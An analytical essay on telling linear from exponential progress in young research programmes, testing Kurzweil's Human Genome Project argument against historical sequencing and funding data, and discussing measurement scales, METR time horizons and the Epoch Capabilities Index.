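# Linear or exponential: how to judge whether an early AI research programme is speeding up

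## How one per cent done can mean halfway

A research programme is a sustained effort by one or more groups towards a stated goal, using a shared approach. Its funders, its researchers and people planning around its result want to know how much longer it needs. The natural way to estimate this is to extrapolate from the share of the work already finished and the time that share took. This works when the pace is steady, as in digging a canal, but it can be wrong by centuries for a programme that keeps getting faster, because such a programme does most of its work near the end. The error matters for young AI research programmes, which may have finished very little while their supporters expect progress to compound.

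Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, made a much-repeated argument for patience based on the Human Genome Project, the international effort begun in 1990 to read the whole sequence of human DNA. O'Keefe (2007) reported the argument in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, a profile for Fortune magazine. The project was scheduled to take fifteen years. After seven, only 1% was done, and critics called the goal impossible. But 1% that doubles every year for seven years reaches 100%, so the project was "right on schedule". Kurzweil made the same case in a 2010 open letter, placing the 1% mark halfway through the fifteen years and seven doublings from completion.

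### The arithmetic

Suppose first that progress is linear, meaning that the programme does the same amount of work in each period. If the first 1% takes seven years, the remaining 99% takes 99 × 7 = 693 years.

Now suppose that progress is exponential, meaning that the total is multiplied by the same factor in each period, and that it doubles every year. The programme goes from 1% to 2%, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%, and passes 100% during the seventh year, after log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. A programme that has done 1% in seven years therefore has about seven centuries left if progress is linear, but less than seven years left if the total doubles every year, which would put it about halfway through its life.

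One per cent is also halfway between 0.01% and 100% when progress is counted in doublings. The *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* reports that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, or 0.01%. Going from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold increase, as is going from 1% to 100%. Each takes about 6.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, the whole process would take a little over thirteen years and finish close to the actual completion date of 2003. The two endpoints don't show whether the project doubled steadily in between.

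The biochemists in the same passage expected the job to take a century or longer, which is odd, because Kurzweil's argument depends on their having extrapolated linearly. At one ten-thousandth of the job a year, a linear extrapolation gives ten thousand years. Anyone who said "a century" was already assuming an average pace a hundred times faster than the current one, so the disagreement was over how much the work would speed up.

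The two forecasts are also sensitive to errors in different numbers. If the true figure after seven years is 0.5% rather than 1%, the linear forecast roughly doubles, from 693 years to 1,393, while the exponential forecast grows by only one year. If the doubling time is three years rather than one, the exponential forecast triples to about twenty years and the linear forecast doesn't change. An exponential forecast can therefore be made with a rough estimate of how much is done, but it needs a good estimate of the doubling time, which "1% after seven years" does not provide.

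### Four shapes of growth

The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a single equation that covers most of the cases. Let A be the amount of progress so far. Then

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

where k is a constant and r fixes how strongly the present level feeds into the present speed. With r = 0 the level has no effect on the speed, and growth is linear. With r = ½ growth is quadratic, faster than linear but slower than exponential. With r = 1 the speed is proportional to the level, and growth is exponential. With r above 1 even the percentage growth rate rises, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. That is hyperbolic growth.

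The equation for an S-curve, or logistic curve, has one more term than the exponential equation. Ord writes it as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term is negligible and the curve is very nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Growth per period rises until the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and then falls.

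The four imaginary programmes in the table all start at 1% done. The linear one adds a seventh of a percentage point a year. The exponential one doubles every year. The S-curve starts at almost the same pace as the exponential but levels off at 20% of the goal. The hyperbolic one is 8/(8 − t) per cent done after t years.

| Years after the 1% mark | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
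| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.14% | 2% | 1.9% | 1.14% |
| 2 | 1.29% | 4% | 3.5% | 1.33% |
| 4 | 1.57% | 16% | 9.1% | 2% |
| 6 | 1.86% | 64% | 15.4% | 4% |
| 7 | 2% | past 100% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Reaches 100% after | 693 years | 6.6 years | never | 7.9 years |

After two years, the programme that will never finish is 3.5% complete, and the exponential one is 4% complete. The hyperbolic programme looks linear for just as long. It is 8% complete after seven years and finishes eleven months later.

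Nobody should take the infinity in a hyperbola literally, and Ord thinks hardly anyone in the field does. The formula stops matching reality at some point before its final date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population in 1960 and got an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Writing a month before that date, they noted that the population was still finite. Growth can also outpace every exponential and yet stay finite at all times, as in Ord's example, dA/dt = A·log(A).

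Only exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Growth of 26% a day means a doubling time of three days, and 9% a day means about eight. In the hyperbolic column the doubling time keeps halving, from four years to two to one. The linear programme takes seven years to double the first time and fourteen the next.

This is why people who suspect exponential growth plot it on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal amounts, but on a logarithmic axis they represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 32 to 64. Exponential growth climbs one such step every doubling time, so it appears as a straight line. Linear growth flattens out, hyperbolic growth steepens, and an S-curve starts straight and then levels off. The first 1% of the work can take up as much height on the chart as the remaining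 99%, which makes a programme that has done only 1% look further along than it is.

### Why a young programme is the hard case

The shape would be fairly easy to see with a long record and a good measure, but a young programme has few observations, and almost any curve can fit a few observations. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives an example using the numbers 3, 20 and 148, at equal intervals. The simplest polynomial through them is a parabola, but an exponential also fits them to within rounding. Two steps later, the parabola reaches 737 and the exponential about 8,100.

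More data helps less than one would hope. Researchers still disagree about the shape of growth in AI capabilities, despite having a numerical measure and years of published results. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with 50% probability. METR fitted an exponential to that record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to it and gets a smaller error, though the paper acknowledges that its model has more parameters and that the comparison is not rigorous.

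Li and colleagues studied a related problem, calculating how many improvements an observer must see to tell steady exponential growth from growth that accelerates. Their imaginary observer sees each improvement and its exact arrival time, and knows the starting rate and the size of the acceleration to look for. If the acceleration is small, the observer needs about 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3) improvements for a 5% risk of error in either direction, where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement. That is roughly 70 if every improvement makes the next arrive 1% faster. If the observer does not know how large the acceleration might be, no fixed number is enough, because the acceleration could be too small to detect with that many. Li and colleagues note that real observers see only manuscripts, experiments and product releases.

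The Human Genome Project could measure its progress because the genome has about three billion letters and a laboratory can count the ones it has read. A programme that aims to understand how a neural network reasons, or to show that an AI system will stay under human control, has no such total. An estimate that it is one per cent done is therefore somebody's judgement, and it may not make sense to talk about that figure doubling.

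The people best able to make that judgement usually work in the programme, and they have reasons to be hopeful, since their jobs, their reputations and sometimes their investors' money depend on it. Kurzweil, for example, was charging $25,000 a speech at the time of the Fortune profile, had given forty in the previous year, and was raising money for a hedge fund. He also believed that technology as a whole was near its own 1% moment. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who had a $20,000 bet against Kurzweil on machine consciousness, told O'Keefe that Kurzweil was "very good at having a lot of curves that point up to the right". Having a stake in the outcome doesn't change whether progress is exponential. But people in any programme with almost nothing to show can say "we are at 1% and right on schedule", even if the programme will never finish.

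### The bias against exponentials

Kurzweil explains the doubters by saying that even scientists are stuck in an "intuitive linear view". Experiments provide good evidence for something close to this. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. According to Wagenaar and Timmers, people behaved as if they applied the right rule but with too low a growth rate, typically less than a fifth of the true exponent. Showing people more points made their estimates worse. In the 1978 experiment, with 128 psychology students at Leiden, those who saw three points of a series gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven points covering the same stretch, and the higher estimates were nearer the truth.

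Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, ran a more recent test in March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, with 227 Swiss university students from outside mathematics and the sciences. They asked one group how many infections a country would have after thirty days if it started with 974 and the number grew by 26% a day. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. A second group got the same problem with the growth described as a doubling every three days. Its median guess was 256,000, seventeen times higher but still far too low. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it, since more than 80% of each group thought that most other participants had guessed too low. The bias was smaller when growth was slower. With a doubling every eight days, the median guess was 15,000 and the true figure was about 13,000.

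How the data are displayed also affects people's forecasts. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) found that 521 people extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponentials. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports another experiment from the pandemic, in which forecasts came close to the true values when the graph had a logarithmic axis.

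These experiments tested how people handle series that the experimenters had chosen to be exponential. The results don't show how often real programmes grow that way. Someone who discounts steep curves because most of them level off would fail these tests but might do rather well outside them. The bias is a reason to calculate the growth on paper, but it isn't evidence that a particular programme will take off, because people who are bad at compounding can still be right to doubt that the programme is growing exponentially.

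### Three questions inside one claim

Kurzweil's argument moves quickly from a count to a curve to a law, and it is worth slowing down.

In the Fortune version, the 1% is the share of the project that was "done". In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 opinion piece, the 1% is again a share of the human genome, but the thing that doubles every year is "the amount of genetic data", which is a different quantity. Data can pile up from mice and bacteria, or from reading the same stretch of human DNA again, without bringing the human sequence closer to completion. The goal can also change. Kurzweil has also written that finishing the genome was only the beginning of a more daunting process, that of understanding it. If the goal is understanding, the work was not 100% done in 2003, and nobody knows what the true percentage was.

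Even with the count settled, two figures, 1% at one date and 100% some seven years later, are not enough to show the shape of the growth. Yearly doubling would fit both figures. So would linear progress after a slow start, with a programme spending its first seven years building machines and then running them at a flat 15% a year. Telling these apart requires the figures for the years in between. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who, at the 1% mark, wants to know whether to expect more of the same.

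In Ord's equation, growth is exponential because its speed is proportional to the level, as when a larger population of animals has more young. DNA sequences in a database do not produce more sequences, so if the total doubled every year, something else caused it: better machines, cheaper chemistry, more laboratories or more money. Kurzweil's answer is the "Law of Accelerating Returns", by which the power of technology grows exponentially, but this describes the growth without explaining its cause. The cause matters because it determines how long the doubling can last. If output doubles each year only because spending does, seven more doublings require someone to agree to fund a yearly budget 128 times the present one.

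## What produced the Human Genome Project's growth curve

American funding for the Human Genome Project rose from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* page. That is a fivefold increase in thirteen years, far short of doubling every year. The share of the genome that the project had read rose from about 1% to 99% in six years. Most of that growth must have come from something other than the total budget, and the project's records are good enough to show what it was.

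### Thirteen years of counting

The project produced two grades of sequence. Finished sequence has fewer than one error per 10,000 letters and no gaps that the technology of the day could close. Draft sequence has about one error per 100 letters and has gaps. The shares below are percentages of about three billion letters, and each is given with the month it was counted.

| Year | Finished | Finished or draft | Cost per finished letter | US budget ($ million) |
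|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | – | – | – | 87 |
| 1991 | – | – | – | 135 |
| 1992 | – | – | – | 164 |
| 1993 | – | – | – | 169 |
| 1994 | – | – | – | 190 |
| 1995 | – | – | – | 223 |
| 1996 | – | – | – | 243 |
| 1997 | 1.3% (May), 2.7% (Nov.) | – | $0.50 | 267 |
| 1998 | 6% (Oct.) | – | $0.50 | 304 |
| 1999 | 8.7% (March) | 16% (March) | $0.20–0.30 | 316 |
| 2000 | 24% (June) | 87% (June) | – | 361 |
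| 2001 | 55% (Nov.) | 97% (Nov.) | – | 395 |
| 2002 | – | – | under $0.09 | 434 |
| 2003 | 99% (April) | – | – | 437 |

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found about 80 million letters of human sequence in public databases in November 1997, counting only unbroken stretches of 10,000 or more (JASON, 1997). Half of it was less than six months old. *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, from the National Human Genome Research Institute, which ran the larger part of the American effort, gives a total of 480 million letters for March 1999, of which 260 million were finished.

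When the draft was announced on 26 June 2000, the project had covered 97% of the genome, sequenced 87% and brought 24% to the finished standard, according to Walgate's *Public or private?*. The consortium's paper the following February put the draft's coverage at 94%, according to The Scientist's *The Human Genome Consortium paper* (2001). The November 2001 figures come from Francis Collins, the head of NHGRI, in Maher's *A Flood in Genomics*. The final figure, from NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), is a percentage of only the gene-containing part of the genome.

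Even allowing for these changes of definition, the curve isn't a steady exponential. Finished sequence doubled in six months in 1997, then about every ten months until the middle of 2000. After that, doubling took longer, but the amount added per year kept rising, from about 12 percentage points up to June 2000 to 22 up to November 2001 and 31 from then to the end. A total grows quadratically when the amount added each year rises by roughly equal steps. The combined total of finished and draft sequence followed a different curve, rising from 16% to 87% in fifteen months and doubling about every six months.

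### Checking Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil's figure of 1% after seven years is fairly accurate. The project officially began on 1 October 1990, and the count stood at 1.3% in May 1997, so it passed 1% after six and a half years or a little less. Some of those letters were sequenced before the project began, since JASON described the 80 million as the accumulation of twenty years. The percentage also depends on how long a stretch must be to count. An older tally in JASON's report has 16 million letters (0.5% of the genome) in stretches of at least 100,000 letters, 39 million (1.3%) in stretches of at least 10,000, and 50 million (1.7%) in stretches of at least 1,000.

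The amount of finished sequence doubled once a year on average, but it did not grow at a steady rate. Steady yearly doubling from May 1997 would have brought the total to 3.6% in October 1998, 11% in June 2000, 30% in November 2001 and 81% in April 2003. The actual total was higher on all four dates, and in June 2000 it was more than twice the predicted level.

The project finished about six years after the 1% mark, and Kurzweil's rule allows seven. "Right on schedule" understates this, because the schedule ran to 2005. But "finished" did not mean that the whole genome had been sequenced. When the project's leaders adopted 2003 as their target, their advisers worried that someone could simply declare the genome complete, according to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998). They settled on the portion that laboratories could stably copy and sequence with the technology of the time,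 which left out the highly repetitive DNA around the middle of each chromosome. The finished sequence had 2.85 billion letters, or 89% of the 3.2 billion that the consortium estimated for the whole genome.

The story's account of the critics is its weakest part, because the well-documented critics spoke up before the project began or as it was starting. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, a history by Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, NIH staff who worked on the project, recalls scientists who thought the job impossible in the planned time or at the planned cost. Other opponents thought the sequence would have little scientific value, or that the money should be spent elsewhere. The geneticist Sidney Kushner, in a letter published in The Scientist as *Gene Sequencing*, pointed out that nobody had yet sequenced the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome has four million letters.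 Even viral genomes of about 49,000 letters had taken considerable effort. In February 1988, the month in which the National Research Council recommended the project, the biologist David Baltimore expressed caution in a keynote address, according to The Scientist's *NAS Report*.

None of these people projected a straight line from the 1% reached after seven years. The closest thing to a sceptic's verdict from 1997 is JASON's, which was much milder than "impossible". JASON called the required scale-up sobering and wrote that most observers thought, correctly as it turned out, that the 2005 goal would need significant advances in technology.

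The version in *The Singularity Is Near* has a different problem. It says that biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome, which is 300,000 letters. According to Collins, Morgan and Patrinos in *The Human Genome Project*, the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s could produce about 1,000 letters a day, or 365,000 a year. The one ten-thousandth therefore looks very much like the annual output of one good laboratory, whereas the 1% figure for 1997 covered everything in the world's public databases. Joining the two into one curve mixes a yearly rate with an accumulated total, and one laboratory's output with that of dozens.

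### From maps to factories

The count was low in 1997 because the project's planners had put other work first. NIH and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the plan for the first five years, set goals of mapping the genome, improving the tools and sequencing only 10 million letters of human DNA, a third of one per cent. The machines of the time could read about 700 letters at once, so a laboratory had to break DNA into short overlapping pieces, read each piece and reassemble them. The maps came first because their landmarks show where the pieces belong. Researchers completed the genetic map in 1994 and the physical map, with 52,000 landmarks, in 1998. They also practised on smaller genomes, finishing yeast in 1996, *E. coli* in 1997 and a roundworm in 1998.

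Large-scale human sequencing started with pilot projects in 1996. Oncology News International's *New Awards for DNA Sequencing* describes six NIH grants of between $1 million and $6.7 million a year. *Contemplating the End of the Beginning* describes both excitement and a sobering sense of the job's size at the consortium's first meeting, held in Bermuda that year. Over the next three years, the pilots automated the slow work of preparing the DNA, running the reactions and tracking the samples. By March 1999, they had cut the cost of sequencing a letter of DNA to between 20 and 30 cents.

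The project then switched to new machines that sorted DNA fragments by length in thin capillaries. This took much less labour than the older method, in which technicians poured slabs of gel by hand and ran the fragments through them. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Robert Waterston, who directed the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, named better sequencers first when he explained the acceleration at a conference in 2000. Collins and his co-authors recall that the machines were brand new in 1999 and performed poorly for their first few months.

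By January 2000 the twenty centres were together reading 1,000 letters a second. Collins and his co-authors compare this with the 1,000 a day of the mid-1980s. That is an 86,400-fold increase, but it again measures twenty centres against one laboratory. The increase per centre is about 4,300-fold.

The public project gained a private competitor in May 1998, when Craig Venter, who ran a private genome institute, and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines, announced the company that became Celera. It planned to sequence the genome by 2001 for $150 million to $300 million, according to Smaglik, in *Privatizing the Human Genome?* Four months after the announcement, the public project moved its own finishing date from 2005 to 2003. Collins admitted that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but insisted that the public centres could meet the new date and would have tried for it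 anyway. Richard Gibbs, who led the centre at Baylor College of Medicine, said that the project was already two years ahead, but many people in the private sector didn't believe him or Collins.

Celera's influence is clearer in the next decision. At a meeting in Houston in February 1999, Collins proposed finishing a draft by the spring of 2000, eighteen months early. That required a tenfold rise in output within months. According to Collins and colleagues, all the centres had found that attempts to grow more than two- or threefold in a year nearly always failed. One reason they give for trying anyway is the fear that the sequence might be available only to paying subscribers.

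The draft also let centres work faster by postponing the slowest work, closing gaps and resolving errors, which took up to half the effort at some centres in 1997. The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) records that the project's first two billion letters took almost 15 billion raw ones, or about seven and a half readings per letter counted. With that much repetition, a rate of 1,000 raw letters a second would cover the genome in under nine months. So part of the rise to 87% came from faster machines and part from counting a rougher product.

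The Scientist's *The Long Road to a Complete Human Genome* attributes the 1999 acceleration to better technology, the successful pilots and private competition. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, because their effects depended on one another. Celera's plan depended on the new machines, and the public centres could promise a draft only because the pilots had gone well.

### Cheaper letters and more money

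We can separate the fall in price from the rise in spending. In 1997 JASON put the world's large-scale sequencing capacity at roughly 100 million letters a year and the lowest cost at 50 cents a letter, so running at full capacity would have cost about $50 million a year. By November 2002 the project could finish 1,400 million letters a year at less than 9 cents each, or about $126 million a year.

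Capacity therefore grew 14-fold in five years, or about 3.8 doublings. The cost per letter fell by a factor of 5.6, which accounts for about 2.5 of those doublings, and the implied spending rose by a factor of 2.5, which accounts for about 1.3. These numbers are rough because the 1997 capacity is an estimate for the whole world, the dollars are not corrected for inflation, and some of the extra money paid for the automation that made sequencing cheaper. Still, only a large error would make extra spending the larger contributor. The price fall before 1997 is less certain. Guyer and his co-authors credit the whole project with a reduction of at least five orders of magnitude, which would mean a starting cost of at least $9,000 a letter. That is hard to reconcile with a 1990 plan that aimed for 50 cents within five years.

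The whole American budget rose by only 63% between 1997 and 2002, so sequencing must have taken a growing share of it. For most of its life the project spent the bulk of its money on other things, including maps, model organisms, software and ethics. As the maps neared completion, NHGRI moved its grantees on to sequencing. In December 1997 it was proposing $60 million a year for large-scale human sequencing, but the heads of the sequencing centres said this might not be enough. Some wanted as much as the institute's entire budget reserved for it. Fifteen months later NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three centres, while the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, made about $77 million available to the Sanger Centre near Cambridge for one year.

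Managers held back production while the cost was high, then moved money into it as the cost fell. The higher spending and lower cost multiplied to raise output, which is a different mechanism from compounding.

### Why the percentage meant something

In 1997, anyone could check a claim that the project was 2.7% done, because the genome's length was known to within a few per cent and its letters could be counted as nearly equal units of work. Most research has neither a known total nor interchangeable units. Even the genome's letters were only roughly interchangeable, since the repetitive regions were much harder to sequence, and the final count left out the hardest of them.

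The work was also easy to divide. Twenty centres in six countries could each take a region without waiting for the others' results, so adding a centre added output. The project also tracked its unit cost from the beginning. The 1988 report that recommended the project called for quantitative goals, the 1990 plan set a price target, and by the end NHGRI staff received weekly reports of the finished letters each centre had deposited.

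The cost figures were less reliable than they look in a table. The heads of the centres complained in 1997 that NHGRI's method was too simple, amounting to "dollars in, bases out" (a base is a letter of DNA). JASON warned that laboratories and countries did their accounts differently. But everyone was at least arguing about the same quantity, the cost per letter, and if an estimate of it was off by half, the forecast was off by a calculable amount.

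### The view from 1997

Suppose an observer in November 1997 had JASON's figures and wanted a finishing date. A foolish linear forecast would divide the 80 million letters done so far by the project's seven years, giving 11 million a year and a wait of about 250 years. A sensible linear forecast would use the current pace of 80 million letters a year, giving a wait of 36 years. The difference between these two forecasts is far larger than the difference between the second and the actual wait.

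Extrapolating the curve gives the opposite error, a finish date that is too early. The total had just doubled in six months, and at that rate a little over five more doublings would have completed the genome in mid-2000. The draft did appear then, but the finished sequence took almost three years longer. Someone who assumed Kurzweil's yearly doubling would have correctly predicted early 2003, but the 1997 data gave no reason to choose a doubling time of one year.

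The plan implied a finish in 2005, about two and a half years too late, but it was still the better evidence because it explained the small percentage. *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins and Galas, 1993) set a target of 80 million letters, from humans and other organisms together, by September 1998. Even if all of them had been human, a project that met this target would have been less than 3% done after eight of its fifteen years, and exactly on schedule. The human sequence alone reached 80 million letters ten months early. Congress had also authorised money through to 2005, and funding matters more to a forecast than the shape of a growth curve.

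Collins and Galas wrote that their target assumed an exponential increase in sequencing capacity. JASON worked out what the rest of the schedule implied, which was an average of 400 million letters a year, or a capacity that started at 50 million and doubled every eighteen months for seven years. The growth curve was therefore not really independent of the plan, because the plan required exponential growth before it appeared in the data. People then had to meet that requirement with machines and money.

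At the December 1997 meeting, the heads of the centres were optimistic about meeting the 2005 target, but several said it was unclear where the next halving of the cost would come from. Only one centre planned to reach 100 million letters a year. JASON thought that none of the radically new technologies was ready and recommended improving the existing one, which is essentially what happened. The official forecasts for individual centres were also cautious. Advisers to the U.S. Department of Energy proposed that its new sequencing institute aim to cut the cost from 50 cents in 1999 to 20 cents in 2003, but the project as a whole was below 9 cents by the end of 2002.

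An observer in 1997 also had reasons to discount the plan. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, participants in a 1993 planning meeting already expected to miss the goal of 10 million human letters by 1995. Collins and Galas reported funding of $171 million for 1993 against a projected need of $219 million, and warned that sequencing was still too slow to do the whole genome. By 1997, the plan had one probable miss and one early success behind it. The project's experts were unsure how to cut costs, and the work had to go four or five times faster than its current pace. The project was risky, but the remaining risks were in engineering and funding, and there were figures for both.

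## Why the shape of progress depends on the scale

The Human Genome Project kept speeding up when measured by the number of letters of DNA it had finished, but slowed down when measured by how often that number doubled. This did little harm because everyone agreed to count letters. When people haven't agreed on a unit, they can argue for years about whether a programme is accelerating, even if they agree about everything that has happened in it.

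### What each kind of scale lets people say

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how freely one can change their numbers without losing information. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates his principle with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a sound conclusion about length must hold in both.

An ordinal scale shows which of two things is greater but not by how much. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, records only which materials can scratch which. Any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table in which Stevens also counted raw scores as ordinal.

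On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is half the rise from 100 °C to 120 °C, and it is still half in Fahrenheit. One can change the unit of such a scale and move its zero, but nothing else. A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Length, money and temperature in kelvins are measured on ratio scales, which can be changed only by multiplying by a constant.

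Judging whether progress is linear requires an interval scale, while judging whether it is exponential requires a ratio scale, because multiples mean nothing without a true zero. For example, the temperatures 1, 2, 4 and 8 °C double at every step, but in Fahrenheit they are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, which don't. The gains still double in Fahrenheit (1.8, 3.6, 7.2), so an interval scale is enough to show acceleration. An ordinal scale can't show acceleration because it gives only the order of the values, not the size of the gains.

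Relabelling the levels can make any record that rises without a pause look linear or exponential. If we label each level with the year in which the programme reached it, the record is a straight line, with level 3 in year 3 and level 4 in year 4. If we then replace each label n with 2ⁿ, the level doubles every year. Both scales keep the levels in the same order, so if the numbers mean only that order, we can't say whether progress is exponential until somebody fixes a unit.

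### One chess player, three curves

The Elo system in chess is a well-tested scale that shows the effect. A player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning. Suppose a player starts 400 points below an opponent whose rating stays fixed, and gains 50 points a year. Each year multiplies the player's odds by 10^(50/400), or 1.33, so they double about every 2.4 years. The last column gives the expected score, which counts a draw as half a win.

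| Year | Rating relative to opponent | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 20 | +600 | 32 | 97% |
| 24 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The player's rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score follows an S-curve with its inflection point in year 8. After that year, the player's progress appears to slow when measured by expected score and to speed up when measured by odds.

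One reason to prefer the odds is that they form a true ratio scale. Lewis (2026), who credits Ord for the point, explains in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that zero strength means losing to everybody and that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent. But the odds measure winning, which is not quite the same as playing well. The best chess programs never lose to a human, so by their odds they are infinitely better. Lewis attributes their record more to the absence of clear mistakes than to brilliant moves, and is reluctant to call that infinitely better chess.

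He also gives an example from hiring. Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect a 1% difference will nearly always choose Alice, while one who can only detect a 50% difference will choose Bob almost as often as Alice. Elo ratings based on the first employer's choices would show a large gap between the candidates, and ratings based on the second's would show a small one, even though the candidates' productivity is the same in both cases.

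### Two scales for AI

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built METR's time horizon from 170 tasks, nearly all in software and AI research, that take people between one second and thirty hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, t. For the rest they used estimates. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and they then fitted, for each system,

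P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The time horizon h is the task length t at which the probability of success is 50%. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Written as odds, the formula becomes (h/t)^β to 1, which is the chess formula with the task in place of the opponent. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, which implies a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. A system would then have odds of a little under 2 to 1 of succeeding on a task half as long as its 50% horizon.

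The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. According to Kwa and colleagues, the horizon of the leading systems doubled every 207 days, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but the systems still became too capable for it. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

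The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses no human times. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it from AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The calculation estimates all three together from the scores. The slope shows how finely a benchmark separates models. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21.

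The benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets two ECI values by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) originally used a different scale, on which GPT-5 had 2.65. The ECI is at best an interval scale, so the 15% difference between 130 and 150 doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

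### The same picture on two axes

The ECI of the leading models has risen in roughly a straight line, while their time horizons have risen exponentially. Lewis argues that these are nearly the same trend plotted on different vertical axes, even though one looks steady and the other explosive, and that neither measures AI capability.

The first half of his argument is well supported. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's score on their original scale. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They estimated that the leading models gain 0.55 units a year, which by the formula is a 7.6-fold yearly increase in time horizon. On the present scale, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon when the index was launched, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Linear growth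 in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon.

Lewis finds the same relation in METR's own data. Each additional 6% of the tasks a system completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon. A test score that rises steadily therefore becomes exponential growth once METR converts it into hours.

Lewis's explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. Research on human response times suggests this, because the times spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale and differences in ability multiply the time needed. METR's contractors, for instance, took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of its code to fix the same problems. On this account, the exponential comes from how long people take to do tasks, and AI systems could be improving linearly. Lewis accepts that the numbers are also consistent with the opposite reading,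 in which time is the real measure and test scores compress it.

He tries to break the tie by arguing that one scale leads to an absurd conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because any quantity that more than doubles adds more than its whole previous total. In November 1997 half of the human sequence in public databases was less than six months old, and nobody found that absurd. The Opus example does show that capability in the everyday sense doesn't grow like a count of DNA letters, but it doesn't provide a better scale.

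### Intervals that come from the formula

The second half of Lewis's argument concerns the ECI's straight line. The index converts scores into capability through σ, which statisticians call the link function, and the choice of that function determines which gains count as equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic function makes the gains from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% each worth one unit of capability. With a linear function, the first gain would be about 1.5 times as large as the second.

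Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve did, so the data hardly favour either choice. Lewis concedes that changing the function would mostly alter the details of the chart and not its overall trend. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

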